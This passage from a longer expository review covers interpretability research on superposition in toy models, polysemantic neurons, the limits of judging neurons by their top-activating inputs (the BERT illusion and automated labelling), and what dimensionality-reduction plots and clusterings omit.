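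Researchers can also use these networks to test interpretability methods. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) describes sparse autoencoders trained on several toy models. For each true feature, the researchers recorded the highest correlation with any neuron and the highest correlation with any autoencoder unit. In every model, the units matched the features better on average than the neurons did. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) similarly uses a toy model to check a method that splits a network's weights into parts.

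### The model and what it assumes

Most of this work goes back to the 2022 toy model of Elhage and colleagues. Its input x is a list of n numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. (In the earlier sections x was a layer's activity. Here that is h.) The network first compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n:

h = Wx.

Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that stores feature i, so h is the sum of these directions weighted by the feature strengths. The network then tries to reconstruct the list:

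x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

For a single feature this means x′ᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ·h + bᵢ), so the network reads each feature along the same direction that stores it.

Training minimises Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The experimenter controls importance and sparsity, S, which is the probability that a feature is zero. Otherwise, the feature takes a random value between 0 and 1.

This design assumes before training that there is a finite list of features, that each has a strength on a single scale, that they occur independently (in the basic version), and that the network's whole task is to output each one separately. Elhage and colleagues also assume, and give reasons for assuming, that features are sparse (most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King, for example), that they outnumber the neurons, and that some matter more than others. Because the finite list is built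 in, no result from the model can be evidence that language models have one. The model can show how a network stores such a list and whether each feature ends up with its own unit. Bhalla and colleagues make a different assumption in their benchmark, whose synthetic data contain known manifolds.

### From one feature per dimension to superposition

Without the final ReLU, the network gains nothing by storing more than m features, so it keeps the m most important. With the ReLU, the outcome depends on how sparse the features are. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and 5 dimensions. When the features were dense, the five most important each got a perpendicular direction and the network ignored the rest. As the features became sparser, the network stored more of them. The less important features were the first to share dimensions, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions,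 and at high sparsity every feature shared its dimensions with others.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, take the smallest case, two features and one dimension. Each feature is independently on with probability p and otherwise off. The network stores the first as +1 and the second as −1, so h = x₁ − x₂. Then ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, unless both are on. When both are on, h is 0 and the network outputs zero for both, so the expected squared error is 2p². If the network instead keeps one feature and outputs zero for the other, the expected error is p. Sharing the dimension is therefore better whenever p is below ½. For features that occur on 1% of inputs, it cuts the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. If the network outputs the dropped feature's average instead of zero, sharing is better only when p is below ⅓.

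This result requires the ReLU. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout of h explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore do badly on a feature that the network stores almost perfectly.

Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks of this size at each of many combinations of sparsity and relative importance. The second feature was either ignored, stored opposite the first, or given the dimension to itself, and the boundaries between these outcomes were sharp. They then trained a larger network, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured what share of a dimension each feature had:

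Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. A feature perpendicular to all the others scores 1, and each half of an opposite pair scores ½. The trained values clustered at a few fractions, each of which belongs to a regular shape: ½ for pairs, ⅔ for triangles, ¾ for tetrahedra, ⅖ for pentagons and ⅜ for square antiprisms (a cube with one face twisted). Different shapes occupied perpendicular parts of the space and so did not interfere with each other. Within a shape, many overlaps are negative, and the ReLU removes a negative false reading at no cost when only one feature is active. Elhage and colleagues thought some of this geometry might be "too elegant to be true", and suspected that it was partly peculiar to their model.

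### Five features in two dimensions

With five features and two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that the network stored two features when all were dense, four when each was absent from 80% of inputs, and all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent from 90%. The pentagon is small enough to work through by hand. Here its features are numbered in order around it, and each direction has length 1. Neighbours are 72 degrees apart, with a dot product of 0.31, and features two places apart are at 144 degrees, with a dot product of −0.81. The table gives the dot product of h with each direction, before the bias and the ReLU, when every feature present has strength 1.

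| Features present | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When feature 1 is present alone, its two neighbours each give a false reading of 0.31. A bias of −0.31 removes both, and the ReLU removes the negative readings, so only feature 1 is left. The bias also lowers feature 1's own reading to 0.69, which the network can correct by making the directions longer. With directions of length 1.20 and a bias of −0.45, feature 1 reads exactly 1 and its neighbours 0. This correction works only at full strength. At strength 0.5 the feature reads 0.28, and below 0.31 it disappears. An interpreter who cares only whether a feature is on or off would not notice this error for strong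 features, but one who needs the strength would be misled.

When features 1 and 2 are present together, the readings also show correctly which features are present. But when features 1 and 3 are present together, each reads 0.19, while feature 2, which is absent, reads 0.62. The bias makes the confusion worse by erasing the two correct readings and leaving the false one.

No better decoder can fix the problem, because the directions of features 1 and 3 add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 2. Together they produce the same activity as feature 2 alone at strength 0.62. Dictionary learning favors explanations with few active features, so it would return feature 2. If features could only be on or off, the length of h would distinguish the two cases, since feature 2 alone would give a length of 1. But all five features together would still produce the same activity as none.

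So an interpreter can read this distributed code as a list when one feature or two neighbouring features are present, but not when the two features are two places apart. How much that matters depends on the training data. If each feature occurs independently on 5% of inputs, two or more coincide on only about 2% of inputs, and getting some of those wrong adds little to the network's overall error.

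Using only two dimensions also exaggerates the interference. In 768 dimensions, random directions typically overlap by 0.036, so ten features at full strength would give an absent feature a false reading of around 0.11. But at any width, the interference grows with the number of active features, which an interpreter of a real network rarely knows.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity is the observation that some neurons have several meanings. Superposition is a claim about feature directions and is one possible explanation of polysemanticity, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) define superposition by two conditions: each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other's, and a single decoder can recover all the features to within a chosen error. Usually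 there are also more features than neurons, in which case some neurons must be polysemantic, as Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) note in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. But polysemantic neurons do not prove that there is superposition, because neurons can have several meanings for other reasons.

The simplest of these is rotation, as in the two-neuron example from the first section. Chance can have a similar effect. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with at least as many neurons as features, so each feature could have had its own neuron. Random starting weights sometimes favoured the same neuron for several features, and regularisation or noise during training then kept those features on that neuron.

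A neuron can also look polysemantic because the network represents something non-linearly. Suppose a network has to multiply two numbers, u and v. It can use the identity uv = ¼(u + v)² − ¼(u − v)² and approximate each square with a few ReLU neurons. These neurons respond to the sum or the difference, so a researcher who varied u and v separately would find that each neuron responds to both, even though the problem has only two dimensions and nothing is in superposition.

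In the most extreme case, a network has no features to find. A network that memorises unrelated names could represent each name as an arbitrary binary number, with one neuron per digit, much like the highly distributed code for coloured shapes. Ordinary training may never produce such a tidy code.

These causes need different remedies. If the features are only rotated, the correct list of features has no more entries than there are neurons, and a sparse autoencoder with many times that number may split real features. If the code is a set of arbitrary digits, a longer list will have entries for the items but not for the digits.

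The basic toy model cannot show when neurons become polysemantic, because nothing in its compressed layer ties features to particular neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to that layer. In networks with ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented a single feature when the features were dense, so at least half of the features were left out. As sparsity rose, more neurons represented several features, and a single network could contain both kinds of neuron. Whether the separate-units claim held for a network of this design therefore depended on the data.

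### Features that occur together

The assumption that features occur independently is one of the least realistic in the basic model, since words and objects tend to occur in groups. Elhage and colleagues found that the network gave correlated features perpendicular directions when it had room, and similar directions when it did not. If there was room for only one of two correlated features, the network stored their sum, so its features no longer matched the ones the experimenter had put in.

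Prieto and colleagues replaced the artificial inputs with real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia, so the features were still known but had natural correlations. They trained the same kind of network on 1.6 million passages. Interference, which is only noise in the pentagon, often helped here. The word "December" strengthened the network's reading of "Christmas", which is useful because the two words tend to appear together. The network reconstructed "Beatles" very poorly when it was the only word present, but in 81% of the test passages that contained the word, the surrounding words improved the result. A reading along the "Beatles" direction therefore partly measures whether the passage is the sort that would mention the Beatles.

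The directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order because neighbouring months occur together more often. Although the directions overlapped, a linear decoder recovered them with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be perfect). In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder reached an R² of at least 0.5 for the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed a decoder with a ReLU to reach that threshold.

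Helpful interference was most prominent when the layer was narrow or when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Prieto and colleagues explain this by the total squared length of the directions. Filtering out interference with a ReLU takes directions of length about 1, so the total is about n. Projecting correlated features onto a shared space of m dimensions reduces the total to m. Language models are commonly trained with weight decay, which may partly explain why related features cluster in them. The regular shapes of the original model do not predict this clustering.

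Similar geometry can arise without any correlation. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to output the direction from one American city to another, using the 1,000 most populous cities. No pair appeared twice, so no cities were correlated. The network nevertheless arranged the cities as a map, and a linear probe fitted to some of them predicted the coordinates of others with an R² of 0.98. The network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the part of the activity that encoded the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed that part. Latitude and longitude describe this network better than a list of 1,000 city features would. The circle of months looks similar, but each month was a separate input feature in that network.

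### Wider layers

It is uncertain which results from small models hold at larger scale. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the original model with 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, about 50 of them active on each input. When the layer was narrow, the network stored some features with directions of roughly equal length and almost entirely dropped the rest, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. It still always stored more features than it had dimensions. As the layer widened, the network dropped fewer features until it stored them all.

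The width at which this happens grows in proportion to k·log(n/k), where k is the average number of active features. For k = 50 and n = 10,000, that expression is about 265, though the true width also depends on a constant factor. Below this width, an interpreter could recover every feature in the network and still miss many that occur in the data. Guo and colleagues describe the stored directions statistically instead of by exact shapes, with overlaps close to those of random vectors. This description predicted both the transition and the error well.

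The same statistics may help explain why larger language models perform better. The average squared cosine between random directions in m dimensions is 1/m, as the previous section showed. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that if a model's error comes mainly from overlap between feature directions, it should also fall as 1/m. In their toy models, the error fell this way across a wide range of feature frequencies when the models stored all the features. When the models stored only the most frequent features, the error depended on how common the features they left out were.

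Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models, treating each token as a feature. The part of the loss that depended on width fell as m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. This exponent is close to the prediction, but it is weak evidence for the mechanism, because width and depth increase together in these models and the toy model has no counterpart to the layers that process text. The researchers also had to add a training term that pulled every direction towards length 1 before their toy models stored all the features, and they did not establish why language models would store all their features without such a term.

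### Computing with shared neurons

Networks compute with features as well as store them. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features, which would take 200 neurons, two per feature, if none were shared. When the features were sparse, the networks shared neurons between features and computed useful approximations. Many neurons had a large weight on one primary feature and small weights on several others. Such a neuron's strongest activity comes almost entirely from its primary feature, while its weaker activity comes from a mixture of features.

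Later attempts to study this show that even a toy model is easy to misinterpret. In 2025 Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. Its error was lower than if it had computed 50 outputs perfectly and ignored the rest, so it seemed to be computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an unintended effect of the design. A connection that bypassed the neurons mixed a little of each input into the other outputs, which amounted to training the network on ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a small mixing matrix. When they set M to zero, the advantage disappeared. A network already trained with the mixing also lost its advantage as soon as training continued without it.

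Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the bypass and changed the measure of error. With squared error, the network still computed only half the functions. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, it computed all 100 about equally well. The simple strategy of computing only half had 28 times this network's error.

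They also worked out how the network encoded features. Each feature activated a set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to the sets of ten to twelve features. The set of active neurons identified the feature, whatever their exact activity values. To test this, they took the values that one feature produced and placed them on another feature's neurons. The network's strongest output was then the second feature, for every pair they tested with sets of equal size. Given the sets, a description with only three adjustable numbers came within 13% of the trained network's error. Although no neuron in this network has a single meaning, a list of 100 features describes the network well. The squared-error network had the same number of neurons and the same task.

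Theory suggests that a network needs far more neurons to compute features than to store them. Shi and colleagues review a result by Adler and Shavit on networks of fixed depth and precision that must be able to compute any chosen set of logical ANDs ("feature 1 and feature 2 are both present"). The number of ANDs such a network can compute grows slightly more slowly than the square of its width, whereas the number of sparse features a layer can store grows exponentially with width. Shi and colleagues also describe a proof by Hänni and colleagues that, if a suitable random layer is wide enough, a weighted sum of its outputs gives the AND of any two features to within a small error. A probe could therefore find "red and square" in a network that has never learned to use the combination.

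## Judging neurons by the inputs that excite them most

Outside toy models, nobody knows the true features in advance, so researchers usually infer a neuron's meaning from the inputs that activate it most. They run a large collection of inputs through the network, record the neuron's activity, and keep the few inputs with the highest activity. Then they look for something these inputs share and use it as the neuron's label, such as "wheel" if the top nine images all contain wheels.

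Neuroscientists have studied single cells in a similar way since the early 1950s (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*). The method takes little compute and works on any network, and the labels often look convincing.

### The activity that the top inputs leave out

The method assumes that each neuron is a separate unit, because it sorts inputs by one neuron's activity and gives that neuron one label. It also comes close to assuming that a neuron is either on or off, since it counts only inputs above the cut-off.

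Suppose a neuron's activity is 3 for pictures with snow, 1 for pictures with a dog, and 0 otherwise. Snow appears in 1% of pictures, dogs appear in 12%, and no picture has both. In a collection of 50,000 pictures, the 500 that excite the neuron most all contain snow, so anyone who looks only at the top hundred will call it a snow neuron. But the snow pictures contribute only 1,500 units of activity, while the 6,000 dog pictures contribute 6,000.

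Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found a real neuron much like this in ResNet-50, an image classifier. Neuron 136 in one of its late layers responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. To measure how much the top inputs matter in general, they also set each neuron to zero in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and error changed on each of 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection.

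| Photographs, starting from the highest activity | Average share of a neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 5,000 (10%) | 31% |
| Top 25,000 (50%) | 77% |

A photograph in the top 15 has about nine times the average effect, but nearly all of a neuron's total effect comes from the other photographs. The total adds up the sizes of all the changes, so thousands of tiny effects can outweigh a few large ones. A researcher worried about rare but drastic behaviour might reasonably give the top inputs more weight than they have in the table.

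### Three readings of one neuron in BERT

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is the classic warning about top-activating inputs. The researchers gave BERT, an early language model from Google, 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the 768 numbers that the last layer produces for a special token representing the whole sentence, and treated each number as a neuron.

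In the Quora questions, the sentences that most excited neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs by artists such as Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash. In the question-answering dataset, they began with a date and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Anyone who used only one of these collections would have found a plausible label and had no reason to doubt it.

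To find out how common this was, two annotators each noted any patterns they saw in 87 sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (a mix of all 768 neurons in arbitrary proportions), or sentences picked at random. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or random ones.

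| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did | Sentences that fitted a pattern, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activity of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Highest activity along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

The annotators were not simply inventing patterns, or they would have agreed on more of the random sets. But the average neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Random directions also did as well as neurons, so the 80% figure is not evidence for the separate-units claim.

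The choice of layer may have made the neurons look worse. The layer's 768 numbers do not come straight from a ReLU or a similar function, so there is less reason to expect features to line up with them than with the direct outputs of such a function. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked informally at two earlier layers and thought the illusion occurred there too, but did not test this fully.

### Why the patterns appear

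Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to where the sentences lie in activation space. The four collections occupy largely separate regions, and a linear classifier identified a sentence's collection with high accuracy. Sentences that are close together also tend to be alike. Similarly, the ten northernmost houses in one city may look alike because they are on the same street, and those in another city may share a different style, although neither style has anything to do with latitude.

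This explanation needs checking because, in 768 dimensions, two sentences can both have an extreme value on one axis and differ on the other 767. The researchers therefore compared the distances among each set's top ten sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two distributions overlapped more when annotators had seen a pattern, with an average score of 0.026, compared with 0.010 when they had not. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004). But complete overlap would score 1, so closeness may be only part of the reason annotators saw patterns.

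A few unusual sentences also appeared repeatedly. One question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the rest took up 48% of all top-ten places. Removing the most distant 10% did not eliminate the illusion. The annotators were another source of error, as one of the six found an average of 1.6 patterns per set and another found 0.56.

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept such as mathematics:

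- A *global* concept has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving along it leads to more sentences about mathematics.
- A *dataset-level* concept has a direction that works only in the region occupied by one collection.
- A *local* concept has no direction. Sentences about mathematics form a cluster, but no straight path leads to steadily more of them.

To look for directions, they divided each collection into five bands by a neuron's activity and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each band. Within a single collection, a token's frequency rose or fell steadily across the bands for 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs. Random orderings would give 1.7%, since only two of the 120 possible orders of five bands are steady. The pattern held in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, when chance would give far less than one in a million. BERT therefore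 has directions with a stable relation to certain words, but most of the relations found in one collection do not hold in all four. The tokens with the most stable relations were mainly punctuation and common words like "can", "is" and "was", which people tend not to notice in a list of ten sentences.

An annotator who reads only a neuron's top sentences can also miss a global concept. If a neuron combines ten global concepts and each sentence expresses only one, the top ten sentences might include one example of each. The annotator would see no pattern, even though each sentence excited the neuron by expressing one of its concepts.

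### Asking people to pick the matching image

The BERT annotators described patterns in their own words, which makes their answers hard to compare. Experiments on vision networks often use a stricter test, where people must apply the pattern to a new image. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024, revised March 2026) used such a test to compare neurons with directions found by dictionary learning. The study recruited 481 participants for three experiments on the image classifiers ResNet50 and VGG16.

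On each trial, a participant saw nine images on the right of the screen that strongly activated a neuron or dictionary element, nine contrasting images on the left, and two new images in the middle. The participant had to choose the new image that shared the pattern on the right, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Each participant did 40 trials, with only neurons or only dictionary elements.

The researchers tested 80 neurons per network and derived one dictionary element from each. They took the 300 images that activated the neuron most, used non-negative matrix factorisation to split the whole layer's activity on those images into ten directions, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. This factorisation is a form of dictionary learning in which neither the directions nor their strengths can be negative. ResNet50's decisions were about as sensitive to the dictionary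 elements as to the neurons, and VGG16's were slightly more sensitive to the elements.

The first experiment, like earlier studies, used images that barely activated the unit as the contrasting set. If these images, shown on the left, were all monkeys, a participant could reject a new picture of a monkey without knowing what the images on the right had in common. The other two experiments therefore used contrasting images from the same object categories as the images on the right, or from the nearest broader category if necessary.

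| Experiment | Correct with neurons | Correct with dictionary elements |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, without the category control | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, with the control | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, with the control | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Assuming participants guessed whenever they didn't recognise the pattern, they recognised it on about 52% of neuron trials and 70% of dictionary trials in ResNet50 with the control. Participants did better with dictionary elements from deeper layers, but the researchers found no reliable relationship between depth and performance for neurons.

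ResNet50 was more interpretable than VGG16 when people judged dictionary elements, but there was no significant difference when they judged neurons. An earlier automated study of neurons had found VGG16 slightly more interpretable. Ranking networks by how interpretable their neurons are may therefore partly measure how well their features line up with neurons.

Colin and colleagues attribute the difference to greater superposition in ResNet50, because its dictionary elements were spread over more neurons. This spread does show that ResNet50's code is more distributed, but it doesn't establish greater superposition, because rotation alone can also spread directions over many neurons.

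The study has other limits. The researchers looked through the trials themselves and found that the category control had worked only partly. They tested only two networks and fitted each dictionary to one neuron's top images, not to the layer's activity in general. The images on the right came from each neuron's top 150, or 0.3% of the collection, so the results give little evidence about weaker activity. The study also lacked a condition with random directions, which is a serious gap given the BERT result, because some of the 76% and the 85% may come from nearby images looking alike.

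Klindt and colleagues had earlier replaced the participants in this kind of test with a measure of image similarity, which agreed moderately well with human choices for the early layers of a ResNet50. By this measure, directions found by clustering were more coherent than single neurons. Accuracy fell for both when the new images activated the neuron or direction less strongly.

### What a neuron-by-neuron account leaves out

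Even if every neuron had an accurate label, someone would still have to read a great many labels to understand a layer. In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared neurons with principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activity varies along them. In one layer of the image classifier AlexNet, the first 42 principal components accounted for 80% of the variation in activity, while it took 2,782 single neurons to account for the same share.

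Principal components are chosen to capture as much variation as possible, so they are bound to do better in this comparison, and only the size of the gap is informative. A fairer test measures what the network uses. In most layers of AlexNet, removing the components with the most variation reduced accuracy more than removing the neurons with the most variation.

Dey and colleagues tested people with images from along the whole direction, not only its top end. Each of 22 participants saw two rows of images for the same direction, one in order and one shuffled, and had to say which row changed coherently from left to right. In every layer, participants did better on average with principal components than with neurons. This is a small study of an old network, but it avoids the main weakness of the top-activation method, because a direction with one meaning at the top and another in the middle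 should be hard to put in order.

However, principal components are not a general replacement for neurons. A layer has at most as many principal components as neurons, so if it stores more features than neurons, some components must mix several features.

### Describing a neuron as a mixture

Another response is to keep the neuron as the unit but describe it more richly. Mu and Andreas, in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), searched for logical combinations of concepts, such as "cat or dog", that matched when a neuron was active. By inserting words or image patches aimed at particular neurons, they could then change the model's behaviour in predictable ways, which suggests that at least some of the descriptions captured something the network uses. But a logical formula has to treat the neuron as on or off. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, in *Towards a fuller understanding of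 neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), divided each neuron's activity into five ranges and found a separate formula for each. This covers more of the neuron's behaviour, but it can leave each neuron with 15 concepts.

Oikarinen and Weng use a weighted sum. Their description of a neuron has the form

activity ≈ w₁·P(dog) + w₂·P(snow) + …

where P(dog) is the probability that the image contains a dog, as estimated by another model or taken from labels. They fit the weights to the neuron's whole range of activity and add concepts, up to ten, only while each one improves the fit enough. This abandons both the single meaning and the on-or-off threshold. It still needs a finite list of concepts, and people supply that list in advance, mostly as category names and common nouns.

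Oikarinen and Weng tested the descriptions by using them to predict activity on new images. In a late layer of ResNet-50, the predictions had a correlation of 0.38 with the real activity, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's real activity with the predicted activity and measured how much the network's error changed. On a scale where 0 is no better than always using the neuron's average and 1 is perfect, the score was 0.07. The description captures part of what activates the neuron but is a very poor substitute for it. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that much of the difficulty arises because many neurons have no simple explanation.

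### Automated labels

Large language models have too many neurons for people to label by hand. In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the work by showing GPT-4 the text excerpts that most activated a neuron and asking what they had in common. GPT-4 then used only the resulting label to predict the neuron's activity on other excerpts, and they scored the label by how well the predictions matched the actual activity. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes the excerpts used for labeling as showing each token with its activity on a scale such as 0 to 10, and reports that using more than five to ten excerpts seems to help little.

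Scores based only on top-activating inputs can be badly misleading because they favour labels that are too general. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active for pets and a test set with two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If raters see only the images that activate the neuron, "animal" gets the same perfect score as "pet", because they all show animals. To notice the mistake, raters would have to see an animal that doesn't activate the neuron, such as the bear.

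The researchers then tested 18 scoring methods by making a correct label worse. They either removed the label from about half of the inputs that had it, or added it to enough other inputs to double the number that had it. A sound score should fall in both cases, but only five methods passed reliably. Correlation passed when the test inputs were a fair sample, but failed when half of them were chosen for activating the neuron most strongly, a sampling scheme that Bills and colleagues had used.

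More recent systems give a neuron several labels. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes one that takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activity, sorts them into five groups by meaning, and has a language model label each group. One neuron in GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI's earlier work had labelled "possibly monosemantic", received labels as different as numbers and time periods, personal experiences, and words like "a" and "an". The system always produces five labels, so the evidence that a neuron responds to several kinds of input is how much the labels differ, not how many there are. Another unit received almost the same label, about units of time, for nearly every group.

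The best of PRISM's five labels scored 0.85 on average at telling relevant text from other text, compared with 0.64 for the earlier method's single label and 0.5 for guessing. Much of this gain comes from picking the best of five. When the researchers gave neurons labels from other neurons, the best of the five still scored 0.65. The correct labels did much better than the swapped ones, so they do contain real information, but the average correct label scored only 0.65. This kind of score also failed the test in which the researchers removed the concept from half of its inputs, so it tends to favour labels that are too specific.

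In the most thorough test with human raters so far, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), Oikarinen, Yan, Kulkarni and Weng examined whether labels for neurons in two vision networks matched the neurons' activity over its whole range. Having people check one label against 50,000 images would cost about $600, so the researchers used a model to choose the most informative images and to help correct for raters' mistakes, which cut the cost to $2.16 per label. They tested five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each network. The best method's labels had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the neurons' activity, so a label explained roughly 4% of the variation in its neuron's activity. Methods built on large language models did no better than simpler ones, partly because they concentrated on the images that excited a neuron most and produced labels that were too specific.

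Newer labelling systems use feedback from the neuron. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) splits a neuron's activity into several meanings and revises each description after checking it against the neuron. This gives a higher correlation than writing a description in one pass. *Automating interpretability with agents* describes agents that sample from the whole activation range and look for similar inputs that don't activate the unit. EleutherAI, a research group, scores labels on examples from every tenth of the range and on random text that leaves the unit inactive.

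These checks matter because a sensible summary can be wrong. *LINE* (2026) reports how strongly different descriptions activate neurons in vision networks. For one neuron, "hen" scored 1.48 and "feather boa" 1.36, but "feathers", the obvious link between them, scored only 0.26.

Evaluations can still depend on a neuron's top inputs even when its description does not. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) derives descriptions from a neuron's weights, then has a language model compare two descriptions on text that strongly activates the neuron. The model is told that a description should win if any one of its themes fits. This allows for neurons with several meanings, but it also rewards a description for listing many themes.

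### What agreement on a pattern proves

When people independently see the same pattern in a neuron's top inputs, they have good evidence that those inputs share a property, but the neuron may not represent that property. Agreement can't show that the neuron is a natural unit, because in BERT people agreed just as often about the top inputs for random directions. It also can't show that the property is enough to activate the neuron, because nobody has checked for inputs that have the property but don't activate it.

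The inputs that excite a neuron most are even weaker evidence of how the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls a neuron polysemantic only if two distinct concepts strongly activate it and changing its activity affects behaviour related to both. Under this definition, the three readings of neuron 221 do not establish that it has three meanings. They may only reflect where the sentences happen to lie in BERT's representation space, with no effect on what BERT does. Testing this would require experiments that change the neuron's activity.

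Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that when a one-sentence label scores badly, it is hard to tell whether the label is poor or the unit is hard to interpret. The correlation of 0.2 is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that the neurons have no simple meaning, that the labelling methods missed their meaning, or that the meaning takes more than a short phrase to express.

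## What two-dimensional plots and clusterings of activity lose

Labelling neurons one at a time is slow and misses whatever is spread across many of them, so researchers often study a whole layer at once. They record its activity on thousands of inputs, treat each recording as a point in activation space, and then project the points onto a two-dimensional plot or sort them into groups. Both methods use every neuron, so neither assumes separate units, but both can reintroduce the other two forms of the discreteness assumption. A plot with well-separated groups of points suggests that the layer has a finite list of states, and a clustering puts each input entirely inside one group, as if membership were on or off.

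### How four common methods work

The axes of a plot made by *principal component analysis* (PCA) are the first two principal components, the directions along which activity varies most. For a layer of 768 neurons, the plot shows two coordinates per input and omits the other 766. Any two points are at least as far apart in activation space as they are in the plot, and points that nearly touch in the plot may differ greatly along an omitted direction.

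*t-SNE* is designed to preserve neighbours rather than distances. For each point, it gives every other point a share of similarity that falls with distance along a bell curve. It adjusts the curve's width for each point so that all points have roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a number set by a parameter called perplexity. It then moves the points around a plane until their similarities there match the original ones as closely as possible.

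UMAP is similar. *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* (Islam and Fleischer, 2025) describes it as two forces, one pulling together points that were neighbours in the full space and the other pushing randomly chosen pairs apart. Repulsion mainly controls the gaps between clusters, and attraction affects how tight the clusters look. UMAP normally makes smaller adjustments as it runs. When Islam and Fleischer kept the adjustment size constant, the same images of handwritten digits could form sharply defined clusters or diffuse ones, depending on the size.

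*k-means* clustering chooses k centres so that points lie close to their nearest centre on average, then represents each point by that centre alone. This resembles dictionary learning with exactly one active entry per input, whose coefficient is always 1. k-means also returns k clusters even if the data has none.

| Method | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Variation along the directions where activity varies most | Everything along other directions, including weak signals that the network uses |
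| t-SNE | Roughly which points are neighbours | How much closer neighbours are than other points, and how extreme outliers are |
| UMAP | Roughly which points are neighbours | Most information about the density of groups and the distances between them |
| k-means | Which centre is nearest | Differences within a cluster, and how close a point was to the border |

### A rolled-up sheet

A curved sheet shows why "how many dimensions does this activity have?" can have several correct answers. Take a strip of paper and describe each point on it by its position t along the strip and s across it. Roll the strip into a spiral, so that each point moves to

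(t cos t, s, t sin t).

If each of 50 neurons then computes its own weighted sum of these three coordinates, the activity space has 50 dimensions, but the activity spans only a three-dimensional subspace, and only two quantities vary independently. In *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?*, Perich (2026) calls these numbers the ambient, embedding and intrinsic dimensions, respectively.

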